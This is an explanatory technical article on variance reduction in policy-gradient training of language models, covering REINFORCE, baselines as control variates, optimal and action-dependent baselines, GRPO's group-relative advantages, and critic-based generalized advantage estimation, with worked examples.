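# Baselines, control variates and group-relative advantages in policy-gradient training

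## How an outcome reward changes a model, and where the noise comes from

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that improve a system by trial and error. The system samples actions from its current probabilities, a grader scores the result, and the algorithm makes actions that scored well more likely. Developers of large language models use these methods after pretraining, especially on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes several complete responses to a problem, the program scores each one, and the update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

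Such an update is noisy because it is estimated from a few random samples. A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from each score to reduce this noise. It is one use of control variates, quantities with a known mean that statisticians use to reduce an estimate's variance without changing its average. Group-relative advantages take the baseline from the scores of the other responses to the same prompt, so each response's advantage depends on how its score compares with theirs. The best-known method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1.

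### A model as a policy

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampler draws the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

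This distribution over responses is the policy. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

An outcome reward is a single score $R(x,y)$ for the finished response, often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with such a reward. They rewarded only the correctness of the final answer and adherence to the required format, and put no constraint on the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *ARCA* (2026) describes sparse outcome rewards with no learned value function (a second network that predicts the reward) as the setting most relevant to recent reasoning models.

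The goal of training is to raise the expected reward. For one prompt, that is the reward of each response the policy might write, weighted by the response's probability. Averaging over prompts $x$ from some collection $\mathcal D$ gives the quantity to maximize:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\Big].$$ When rewards are 0 or 1, $J$ is simply the model's success rate.

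### From reward to update

To climb $J$, one needs its gradient, the direction in weight space that raises it fastest. The checker offers no help here. It returns a 0 or a 1, and nobody can differentiate a verdict. The way round is to differentiate the probabilities instead, which depend smoothly on the weights. For one prompt:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

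The second step uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list, but its last form is an average over responses that the policy itself writes. Sampling $G$ of them gives an estimate:

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}R(x,y_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the score function, the direction that makes response $y_i$ more likely. The name comes from statistics and is unrelated to the grader's score. To update the model, we sample some responses, grade them, multiply each score function by its reward, and step in the direction of the average.

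This is the REINFORCE estimator from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The original rule included a baseline, which the version above sets to zero. Williams also treated the episodic case, in which a network acts for many time steps and receives one reward at the end, as a language model does when it is trained with an outcome reward.

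A gradient estimate computed from random samples can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the gap between the true gradient and the estimate's average over all possible samples. Variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around that average. Williams proved that REINFORCE is unbiased, meaning that its average update equals the learning rate times the true gradient. Han and Hu (2026) add in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that for one fixed prompt, the estimate is unbiased only for that prompt's own gradient, and that drawing prompts at random from $\mathcal D$ makes it unbiased for the gradient of $J$.

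*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) lists high variance as a significant drawback of REINFORCE, since raw rewards can fluctuate widely and destabilize training. Sampling more responses helps, but slowly, because the variance of an average of $G$ independent samples is proportional to $1/G$. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many responses.

Almost every training run uses some form of clipping to limit how far an update may move the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the version used in PPO (proximal policy optimization). Once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction (20% in the paper's best setting) in the favoured direction, moving it further no longer improves the objective. Clipping is a heuristic, and Han and Hu point out that it can lower variance while adding some bias.

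### One number for every token

The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so the contribution of a single response splits up:

$$R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The reward has no index $t$, so the score function of every token in the response is multiplied by the same number. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove the corresponding statement for GRPO, where the shared number is the reward minus the group's mean. They conclude that when a response succeeds through one good step in the middle, its preamble and filler are reinforced as much as that step. Williams noted in 1992 that episodic REINFORCE was especially slow in simulations, which did not surprise him because it works by "spreading credit or blame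 uniformly over all past times."

The reward multiplies every token's score function by the same amount, but some tokens are affected more than others because their score functions differ. A model computes a raw number for each token, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the sampled token had probability 0.6 and two alternatives had 0.3 and 0.1, a reward of 1 pushes the three logits by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. In general, a reward of 1 pushes the sampled token's logit up by one minus its probability, so a token that the model was already 99% sure to write gets a push of 0.01. Stock phrases that the model writes almost every time therefore hardly change, while a filler phrase that it uses half the time can change a good deal.

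In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy criticized how outcome rewards train a model that makes many attempts at a math problem and gets a few right. In those few, he said, "every single token gets upweighted", including the wrong turns, and he called the result noise. He is right about the multiplier, which is positive for every token in a rewarded response. But "noise" covers two different effects. Some of the push on a given choice is luck that cancels out over many batches. Some may persist because the choice tends to appear in successful responses. We can't distinguish the two from one response, and the average effect needs separate analysis.

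### Eight responses, three correct

Suppose a prompt asks how many positive divisors 360 has, and the model writes eight responses. Three end with the correct answer, 24, and five do not. Eight is a realistic number, since the experiments in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) and *Frontier Learning* (2026) also sampled eight responses per prompt.

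Let responses 1 to 3 be the correct ones, and write $s_i$ for the score function of response $i$. With raw 0/1 rewards the estimate is

$$\hat g=\tfrac18\,(1\cdot s_1+1\cdot s_2+1\cdot s_3+0\cdot s_4+\dots+0\cdot s_8)=\tfrac18\,(s_1+s_2+s_3).$$

The update pushes up the probability of every part of the three correct responses. Suppose response 1 restates the question, tries to list the divisors one by one, loses count, and then factors 360 into $2^3\cdot3^2\cdot5$ and multiplies $4\cdot3\cdot2$. The restatement and the abandoned list get the same multiplier as the factorization.

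The five wrong responses contribute nothing to the update. They can still become less likely, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one, so when a token in a correct response becomes more likely, the alternatives at that position become less likely. This loss is spread across all the alternatives, good and bad, in proportion to how likely they already were. If a wrong response starts with the same words as a correct one, those shared words become more likely too.

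Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 competition problems, using only correct responses, which is what raw 0/1 rewards amount to. The model's accuracy on a single try improved, but when given more than eight tries per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training because its answers had become too alike. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) later reported the same rapid loss of variety from positive-only training, along with increasingly short responses.

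Zhu and colleagues trained on wrong responses alone, giving each a reward of −1. This raised accuracy no matter how many tries the model was allowed, and often matched PPO and GRPO. *Rethinking Sample Polarity* found a weaker effect and concluded that the benefit holds only for certain models.

The contrast is odd because the two schemes have the same objective. The probabilities of a correct and a wrong response add up to 1, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second, and the true gradient is the same. The difference in outcome must come from finite samples, from taking several steps on one batch, or from details such as how the code averages over tokens. A change that doesn't affect the average update can therefore still matter a great deal in practice.

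### How luck enters

The restated question is the clearest example of the noise. Suppose the model restates the question half the time, and that this doesn't affect whether it gets the answer right. In the batch of eight, two of the three correct responses and two of the five wrong ones open with a restatement.

Consider the one logit that governs this choice. Its score is $+\tfrac12$ for a response that restates and $-\tfrac12$ for one that does not. The true gradient is zero, since by assumption the habit changes nothing about success. The estimate from this batch is

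$$\tfrac18\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)=+\tfrac1{16},$$

and the update makes restating more common. Another batch with three correct responses might have one restatement among them, or none, or three. The possible estimates are then $-\tfrac1{16}$, $-\tfrac3{16}$ and $+\tfrac3{16}$. They average out to zero, yet no batch with three correct responses can ever return zero. Each one moves the habit up or down on no evidence.

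A response of several thousand tokens contains many choices like this, and the same reward multiplies the score term for each one. The score function of the whole response is the sum of these terms, one per token. Each term has mean zero given the text before it, so the variance of the sum equals the sum of the terms' variances, and longer responses generally produce noisier updates.

Errors that average to zero do not always cancel over a long run, because each update changes the policy that generates the next batch. In the simplest case, given by Williams, a unit has two possible outputs, and both earn a positive reward, one larger than the other. Without a baseline, whichever output the unit produces becomes more likely. The unit therefore follows a biased random walk, which drifts toward the better output on average but can settle permanently on the worse one. The same is true of a two-action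 learner with 0/1 rewards.

Something similar happens in language models, at least small ones. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. The pretraining games seldom showed that switch at the right moment. Of 210 reinforcement-learning runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine rules under test, 138 learned it for none, and 19 landed in between. Of two runs with the same configuration, one could learn the switch for all nine rules and the other for none. The best predictor of the outcome was the expected number of groups of attempts, calculated before training, in which at least one attempt would make the switch and win. A run with an expected count of about 35 such groups had even odds of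 learning to switch.

Those runs already subtracted the group's mean reward, so a baseline does not remove this kind of luck. A choice that the model never samples has no score function in the sum, whatever number multiplies the others. For the choices it does sample, we still need to know how to reduce the noise in $\hat g$ without changing its average, and which choices that average would favour even without noise, although the grader never rewarded them.

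## Subtracting a baseline: what stays the same and what gets less noisy

### Control variates

Suppose a city wants to estimate average household electricity use but can survey only a few hundred homes. The survey also records each home's floor area, and the land register gives the citywide average floor area. If the sampled homes are larger than that average, their average electricity use is probably also higher than the city's, so the city can lower its estimate, using floor area as a control variate.

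In symbols, let $X$ be the noisy quantity whose average we want, and let $Z$ be a quantity that we observe alongside it and whose average we already know. The corrected estimate is

$$X' = X-k\,(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z]).$$

The bracket averages to zero, so $X'$ has the same average as $X$ for any coefficient $k$. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X')=\operatorname{Var}(X)-2k\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)+k^2\operatorname{Var}(Z),$$

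which is a parabola in $k$. The minimum lies at $k^*=\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)/\operatorname{Var}(Z)$, and the variance left there is $(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(X)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Z$. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance, while a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%. The coefficient matters too. Anything between 0 and $2k^*$ helps, $2k^*$ gives back exactly the variance we started with, and a larger correction makes the estimate worse than none.

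### The average update does not move

A baseline $b$ changes each response's contribution to the update from $R\,s$ to $(R-b)\,s$, where $s$ is the response's score function. This is a control variate in disguise. The score function plays the part of $Z$, the baseline is the coefficient, and the known average is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[s]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

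The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their sum has no gradient. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\,s]=\mathbb{E}[R\,s]-b\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\nabla_\theta J.$$

The proof moves $b$ outside the average, which is valid only if $b$ doesn't depend on which response the policy samples. If each response's baseline were its own reward, for example, every update would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

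Apart from that condition, any baseline is allowed. It may depend on the prompt or on the current weights. Each token can have its own baseline, computed from all the text before it, because a token's score function averages to zero given the earlier text. This baseline can't use the token itself or, in general, anything that comes after it.

Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit Williams with proving in 1988 that subtracting a baseline adds no bias to the gradient estimate. Yet a decade later Marbach and Tsitsiklis still believed that any baseline other than the average reward would add a bias proportional to its difference from that average. Weaver and Tao pointed out that the constant of proportionality is a sum of averaged score functions and is therefore zero.

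Suppose the model that restates the question half the time, with no effect on whether it answers correctly, has a true success rate of 3/8 on the prompt. Each response contributes $\pm\tfrac12(R-b)$ to the logit that controls restating, with variance $\tfrac14\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]$. This variance is 3/32 with no baseline and 15/256 with $b=3/8$, a 37.5% reduction. For a behavior like this one, subtracting the success rate $p$ removes a fraction $p$ of the variance, so it helps more on easy prompts than on hard ones.

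In the batch of eight from the previous section, though, subtracting the baseline would leave the estimate at $+\tfrac1{16}$. Four responses restated the question and four did not, so their scores on that logit sum to zero. A baseline corrects for a choice coming up more or less often in a batch than expected from its probability, but not for luck in which of those responses turned out to be right.

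When a habit really does accompany success, the average update strengthens it. Subtracting a valid baseline leaves that average unchanged but makes individual updates vary less.

### The least noisy baseline

A gradient has one coordinate per weight, so "variance" here means the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. For a single sampled response it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(b)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\lVert s\rVert^2\big]-\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert^2.$$

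The last term does not contain $b$. Expanding the first gives a parabola,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^2\lVert s\rVert^2\big]-2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\lVert s\rVert^2\big]+b^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\big],$$

and setting its derivative to zero yields the optimal baseline:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert s\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\big]}.$$

The variance-minimizing baseline $b^*$ is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared length of each response's score function. Responses with long score functions change the model's parameters most, so variance is lowest when the baseline is close to their rewards. Using any other baseline $b$ adds $(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert s\rVert^2]$ to the variance.

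Weaver and Tao used the same squared-score condition in 2001. In *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018), Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues based their derivation for baselines that vary with the situation on a 2004 theorem by Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) and *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) rederived the formula for language models.

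Suppose a policy has two actions and one logit. The better action always earns a reward of 10, the worse one always earns 9, and the policy picks the better action with probability $p$. The score function is $1-p$ when the policy picks the better action and $-p$ when it picks the worse one.

| $p$ | Baseline | Update after better action | Update after worse action | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
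| 0.5 | none | 5 | −4.5 | 0.25 | 22.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 (value function and optimum) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none | 1 | −8.1 | 0.09 | 7.45 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 (value function) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 (optimum) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Without a baseline at $p=0.5$, half of the updates point the wrong way and all of them are about twenty times too large. Subtracting 9.5 makes every update equal the true gradient. At $p=0.9$, subtracting the expected reward of 9.9 removes more than 99% of the variance, and subtracting 9.1 instead removes all of it. Weaver and Tao quote the rule for this baseline from Dayan (1990). With two actions, it weights each action's reward by the *other* action's probability, which here gives $0.1\times10+0.9\times9=9.1$. The weights are swapped because the rarer action's score function is larger in magnitude.

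Each weight in a model has its own best baseline, so no single baseline can cancel all the noise. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2021), in *Coordinate-wise Control Variates for Deep Policy Gradients*, tried using a separate baseline for each weight or each layer. On simulated control tasks, this lowered the variance more than a single baseline did, and with suitable regularization it also sped up learning.

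### Why the value function is not the optimum

The value function at the start of a response is the plain expected reward, $V=\mathbb{E}[R]$. Its distance from the optimal baseline is

$$b^*-V=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(R,\lVert s\rVert^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\big]},$$

so the two coincide only when the reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the score function. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* and Mishra and colleagues nevertheless present the value function as the baseline that minimizes variance. As a general statement that is wrong.

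Using the exact value function as a baseline can increase variance. *ABC* (2026), a paper on control variates for training with checkable answers, shows this for two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. If $p$ is the probability of the rewarded action, the variance of the gradient estimate is $p(1-p)^3$ with no baseline and $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ with the value function. The value function gives the higher variance once $p$ exceeds 2/3, and at $p=0.9$ its variance is 64 times as large. This is the overcorrection described in the general theory, because the optimal baseline is $1-p$ and the value function is more than twice that when $p>2/3$.

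The error probably comes from ignoring the score function. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) explains that researchers often do this without saying so and look for the baseline that best predicts the reward in squared error, which is the value function. Weaver and Tao's main theorem may have added to the confusion, because the average reward is optimal in a limit in their setting, which differs from that of a single graded response. They studied a system that runs forever, with one constant baseline and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. As that factor approaches 1, the best constant approaches the long-run average reward. In their three-state test system, it rose from about 0.6 times the average at a discount factor of 0.4 to almost exactly the average at 0.99.

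Two papers describe the value-function baseline more carefully. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) calls it the standard "near-optimal" choice, and *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) calls it a useful heuristic with little formal justification.

For a language model, how close the value function is to the optimal baseline depends partly on response length. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* assumes that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. The squared length of a response's score function then grows in proportion to its number of tokens, and the optimal baseline becomes a length-weighted average of the rewards. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct and the wrong ones are three times as long. The value function is 0.5, but the length-weighted average is 0.25. Subtracting 0.5 doesn't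 reduce the variance, because 0.5 is exactly twice the optimum, whereas subtracting 0.25 would reduce the part of the variance that depends on the baseline by a quarter. The assumption is crude, because tokens that the model gave a probability near 1 have tiny score functions, but long wrong answers are common enough for the example to matter.

The choice of baseline still matters as the number of samples grows. Han and Hu show that using the optimal baseline instead of the exact expected reward reduces the variance by an amount proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ samples. The variance itself shrinks at the same rate, so the percentage reduction stays the same.

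Even so, Wu and colleagues observed in 2018 that practitioners rarely use the optimal baseline, and *KL for a KL* (2026) derives it but then adopts the value function. One reason is the extra computation. The weights in the formula require the length of each response's gradient, so a naive implementation computes gradients twice, once to measure them and once to apply the baseline. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) avoids the second pass by keeping two running sums, one of reward-weighted score functions and one of plain score functions, and subtracting $b$ times the plain sum from the weighted one once the baseline $b$ is known. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies the same squared-score weights to the rewards of the other responses to a prompt.

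### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline that knew which action the policy had taken could predict the reward better and so remove more noise. The proof above rules it out, unless the algorithm adds back what the baseline took away. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the situation in which a system acts its state. For a language model choosing its next token, that is the prompt and the text so far. Write $h$ for the state, $a$ for the action, $s$ for the action's score function and $\hat A$ for the sampled reward signal. With an action-dependent baseline $\phi(h,a)$ the estimator is

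$$\hat g=\big(\hat A-\phi(h,a)\big)\,s+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\mid h}\big[\phi(h,a)\big].$$

The second term is the correction. The estimator has the right average for any $\phi$, but it is useful only if one can compute the correction exactly or with little noise. With only a few possible actions, one can compute it exactly by summing over them. For robots, whose actions are continuous forces, researchers have used linear approximations or differentiated through the sampling step.

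For example, when the action is a whole response, the perfect baseline is the reward itself. This baseline makes the first term zero, but the correction that remains is $\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[R]$, the gradient we wanted to estimate.

Wu and colleagues found a case that needs no correction. Many robot policies choose the force at each joint independently, given the state. The baseline for one joint can then depend on the forces at all the others, because they carry no information about the force chosen at that joint. On simulated walking robots and a door-opening hand, policies trained with such baselines learned consistently faster than those trained with baselines that used the state alone. Wu and colleagues also tested the method with five random seeds on a synthetic task in which the policy must match a target vector. With 12 dimensions, the new baseline made no difference. With 100,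 training took 136 iterations instead of 150, and with 2,000 it took about 596 instead of 672, or roughly 11% fewer. The method does not carry over to the tokens of a response, because each token influences the ones after it.

Other groups reported far larger gains from action-dependent baselines that do need the correction. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, asked where the gains came from. They split the variance of the estimator into three parts:

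$$\Sigma=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{h,a}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\tau\mid h,a}(\hat A\,s)\big]}_{\Sigma_\tau}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\mid h}\big((\bar A(h,a)-\phi(h,a))\,s\big)\big]}_{\Sigma_a}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{h}\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\mid h}[\bar A(h,a)\,s]\big)}_{\Sigma_h}.$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happens after the action, and $\bar A(h,a)$ is the average of $\hat A$ over $\tau$. $\Sigma_\tau$ is the noise from seeing only one future, $\Sigma_a$ is the noise from trying only one action, and $\Sigma_h$ is the noise from visiting only some states. The baseline appears only in $\Sigma_a$. A perfect action-dependent baseline reduces $\Sigma_a$ to zero, so making the baseline depend on the action can remove at most the part of $\Sigma_a$ that remains with an ordinary baseline.

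On a simulated humanoid, with plain returns as the reward signal, that remainder was small compared with $\Sigma_\tau$, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would hardly have helped. A smoother signal that relies on a learned value function shrank $\Sigma_\tau$ and left some room for such a baseline to help. But when Tucker and colleagues trained networks to supply the baselines, the ones that saw the action did no better than the ones that didn't. Fitting the ordinary value function more accurately would have reduced the variance much more.

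They then read the published code and found other explanations for the gains:

- The program for Q-Prop, one of the best-known methods, rescaled the main term of the estimator but not the correction, which biased the gradient. With both terms rescaled, its advantage over the standard algorithm disappeared.
- Liu and colleagues (2018) had reported variance reductions of up to a millionfold. Their value function fitted poorly, and adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline gave a comparable reduction.
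- Some programs fitted the baseline to a batch and then used it on the same batch. A flexible enough network can memorize the rewards and leave no signal to learn from.

Wu and colleagues' code was not available at the time, so this criticism does not cover their more modest results. Tucker and colleagues also expected action-dependent baselines to help when a single action decides the outcome, such as stepping off a cliff.

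The decomposition is also useful for language models. If we treat each token as an action, much of the noise is likely to be $\Sigma_\tau$, because most tokens are followed by thousands more, and no baseline for that token can reduce it. If we treat the whole response as one action and the grader is deterministic, $\Sigma_\tau$ is zero. The baseline can then reduce $\Sigma_a$, the variance from which responses the model sampled, but not $\Sigma_h$, the variance from which prompts were in the batch.

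### Same average, different destination

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the variance of the gradient estimate is not enough to predict how training goes. The variance is a parabola in $b$ with its minimum at $b^*$, so the baselines $b^*+\epsilon$ and $b^*-\epsilon$ give the same variance and the same average update, yet they can train differently.

The baselines $b^*-\tfrac12$ and $b^*+\tfrac12$ led to different results in an experiment with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with about 88% of its probability on the worthless action and less than 1% on the best. It was trained with natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each step by the probability of the sampled action. With $b^*-\tfrac12$, the policy quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7. With $b^*+\tfrac12$, all fifteen runs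 reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. Some runs with $b^*$ itself also got stuck.

The reason is the sign of $R-b$. When the baseline is low, $R-b$ is usually positive, so whatever the policy does becomes more likely and it soon does little else. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. When the baseline is high, $R-b$ is usually negative, so the policy moves away from what it just did and tries alternatives. Using raw positive rewards has the same effect as using a low baseline, which is why Williams's two-output unit could settle on the worse output.

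The paper also proves that for some three-action problems, natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of converging to the wrong action. With a noisier baseline, set between the best and second-best rewards, it always converges to the right one. The same pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Lower baselines made the policy settle earlier, and the lowest left it unable to reach any goal in the time allowed.

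Chung and colleagues also noticed that the value function, which does not minimise variance, tends to lie above $b^*$ as training proceeds, because the score function shrinks for actions that the policy has learned to favour. This makes it a cautious baseline, and in the three-action test the policy trained with it reached the best action. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) gives a similar example, in which learning over a limited number of steps is slower and less stable with the exact minimum-variance baseline than with the value function. The value function may therefore be a better choice of baseline than the usual argument for it suggests.

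In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) showed that the variance of natural policy gradient grows without limit as the policy becomes certain, with or without the value function as baseline. Variance therefore can't explain why the algorithm sometimes fails without the baseline but always finds the best action with it, given a suitable learning rate. The baseline helps by slowing the policy's commitment to an action. Suppose the policy draws the same mediocre action again and again. Without a baseline, each draw adds a similar amount to that action's logit, so the probability of choosing any other action falls exponentially, and there is a real chance that the policy never tries another one. With the value function subtracted, the updates shrink as the expected reward approaches the reward of the repeated action. The probability of trying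 another action then falls no faster than $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, so another action is certain to come up eventually.

A policy can take a long time to escape a suboptimal action. In a simulation with twenty actions, the policy started with 88% of its probability on an action worth 0.95, when the best was worth 0.97. It took about eight million updates to escape.

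Ordinary policy gradient does not divide by the action's probability, and its variance stays bounded. Chung and colleagues proved that it converges to the better action in a two-action problem, although with a negative baseline it could stay near the worse action for a long time in practice. For language models, these results are a reason to watch how fast a run's outputs lose variety, but they don't predict that the run will fail.

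### Constant baselines of 0 and 1

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested how much the baseline matters in GRPO by replacing the group's mean reward with a constant, either 0 or 1. With 0/1 rewards, a baseline of 0 means training only on correct responses, and a baseline of 1 means only on wrong ones.

The training problems came from physics, chemistry and biology, and included only those that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. The researchers ran each baseline with batches of 8 and 1,024 problems. They also removed GRPO's division by response length and kept training strictly on-policy, meaning that each update used only responses from the current version of the model. All three baselines have the same average gradient up to scale, so the researchers expected similar learning with a large batch. Single-try accuracy was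 comparable for all three at both batch sizes, and the runs levelled off in similar ways.

Zhu and colleagues found a clear difference between the same two extremes, but their single-try results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are fairly close to Rahman's. After training on correct responses alone, the model solved 74.1% of the test problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 11.6% of those in AIME 2025. After training on wrong responses alone, it solved 75.7% and 10.0%. The gap on MATH was large when the model had 256 tries per problem. It then solved 91.2% of the problems after correct-only training, while wrong-only training and the untrained model both reached 96.9%.

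Chung and colleagues' account would suggest that pattern. When half the responses are correct and score functions are equally long for right and wrong answers, the optimal baseline is 0.5. The constants 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5 and give the same variance, but 0 is the committal choice. Training only on wrong responses kept the output of Zhu's model almost as varied as before, unlike training only on correct ones.

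Zhu's result for a second model, Qwen3-4B, fits less neatly. Correct-only training brought no improvement even on single tries, while wrong-only training reached 94.0% on MATH. An obvious possible cause is the training loop, which collected responses to 1,024 prompts at a time and updated on 256 at a time. Most updates therefore used responses from a slightly older version of the model, and clipping could treat upward and downward pushes differently. Rahman and colleagues also raise clipping as a possible cause, and their on-policy setup largely avoids it. But they used different problems and compared the baselines on single-try accuracy. Neither study tested whether a baseline of 0 still makes a model's responses less varied when every update is strictly on-policy.

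## Training a value function to supply the baseline

The examples so far assumed that the expected reward was known. In a real run it is unknown and changes with every update, so PPO estimates it with a learned value function, called a critic. When developers first used PPO to train language models on human preferences, the critic was typically a copy of the language model that output a single number (*Le Critique*, 2026).

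### Fitting the critic

Write $h_t$ for the prompt and all the text before token $t$. The critic's prediction $V_\phi(h_t)$ should equal the average final reward over all the ways the policy might continue from there. Every graded response supplies a final reward $R$, and the simplest recipe uses it as the target at every token:

$$L(\phi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\phi(h_t)-R\big)^2.$$

If the policy succeeds from $h_t$ 30% of the time, each target is still 0 or 1. The average of these targets minimizes the mean squared error, so with enough data the regression approaches the true value of 0.3. But there is rarely enough data for any one prefix, because two long responses almost never share more than their opening words. Most prefixes appear only once, so the critic has to generalize from similar ones.

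PPO trains the policy and the critic together. In each round, the policy generates responses, the critic makes a prediction at every token, and the algorithm combines the predictions and rewards into one advantage per token. PPO then updates the policy with gradient steps on the clipped objective and the critic with gradient steps on its squared prediction error.

### Generalized advantage estimation

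PPO usually computes those advantages with a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who used it to teach simulated robots to run and to stand up. It starts from the change in predicted reward across each token. With the reward only at the finish, and no discounting of later rewards, that change is

$$\delta_t=V_\phi(h_{t+1})-V_\phi(h_t)\quad(t<T),\qquad \delta_T=R-V_\phi(h_T),$$

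and the advantage adds up the changes from token $t$ onward, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per token:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots+\lambda^{T-t}\delta_T.$$

At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $\hat A_t=R-V_\phi(h_t)$, the final reward minus the predicted value. At $\lambda=0$, only the first term remains, so a token's advantage is the change in predicted value from just before it to just after it. Using a later prediction in place of the actual outcome is called bootstrapping, and decreasing $\lambda$ increases it.

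This example uses the correct response to the divisor question in which the model abandons a list before factoring 360. We assume the critic is exact and treat each part of the response as one action.

| Part of the response | Value before | Value after | Advantage, one baseline per prompt | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |
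| Abandoned list | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.625 | −0.075 |
| Factorization | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Multiplication and answer | 0.90 | 1 (reward) | 0.625 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A single baseline per prompt gives every part of the response the same credit, while a critic's baseline changes as the response proceeds. By the time the model multiplies, success is nearly certain, so the multiplication earns little credit at either setting of $\lambda$. Only $\lambda=0$ makes the wasted list less likely even though the response succeeded. Karpathy complained that outcome rewards fail to do this.

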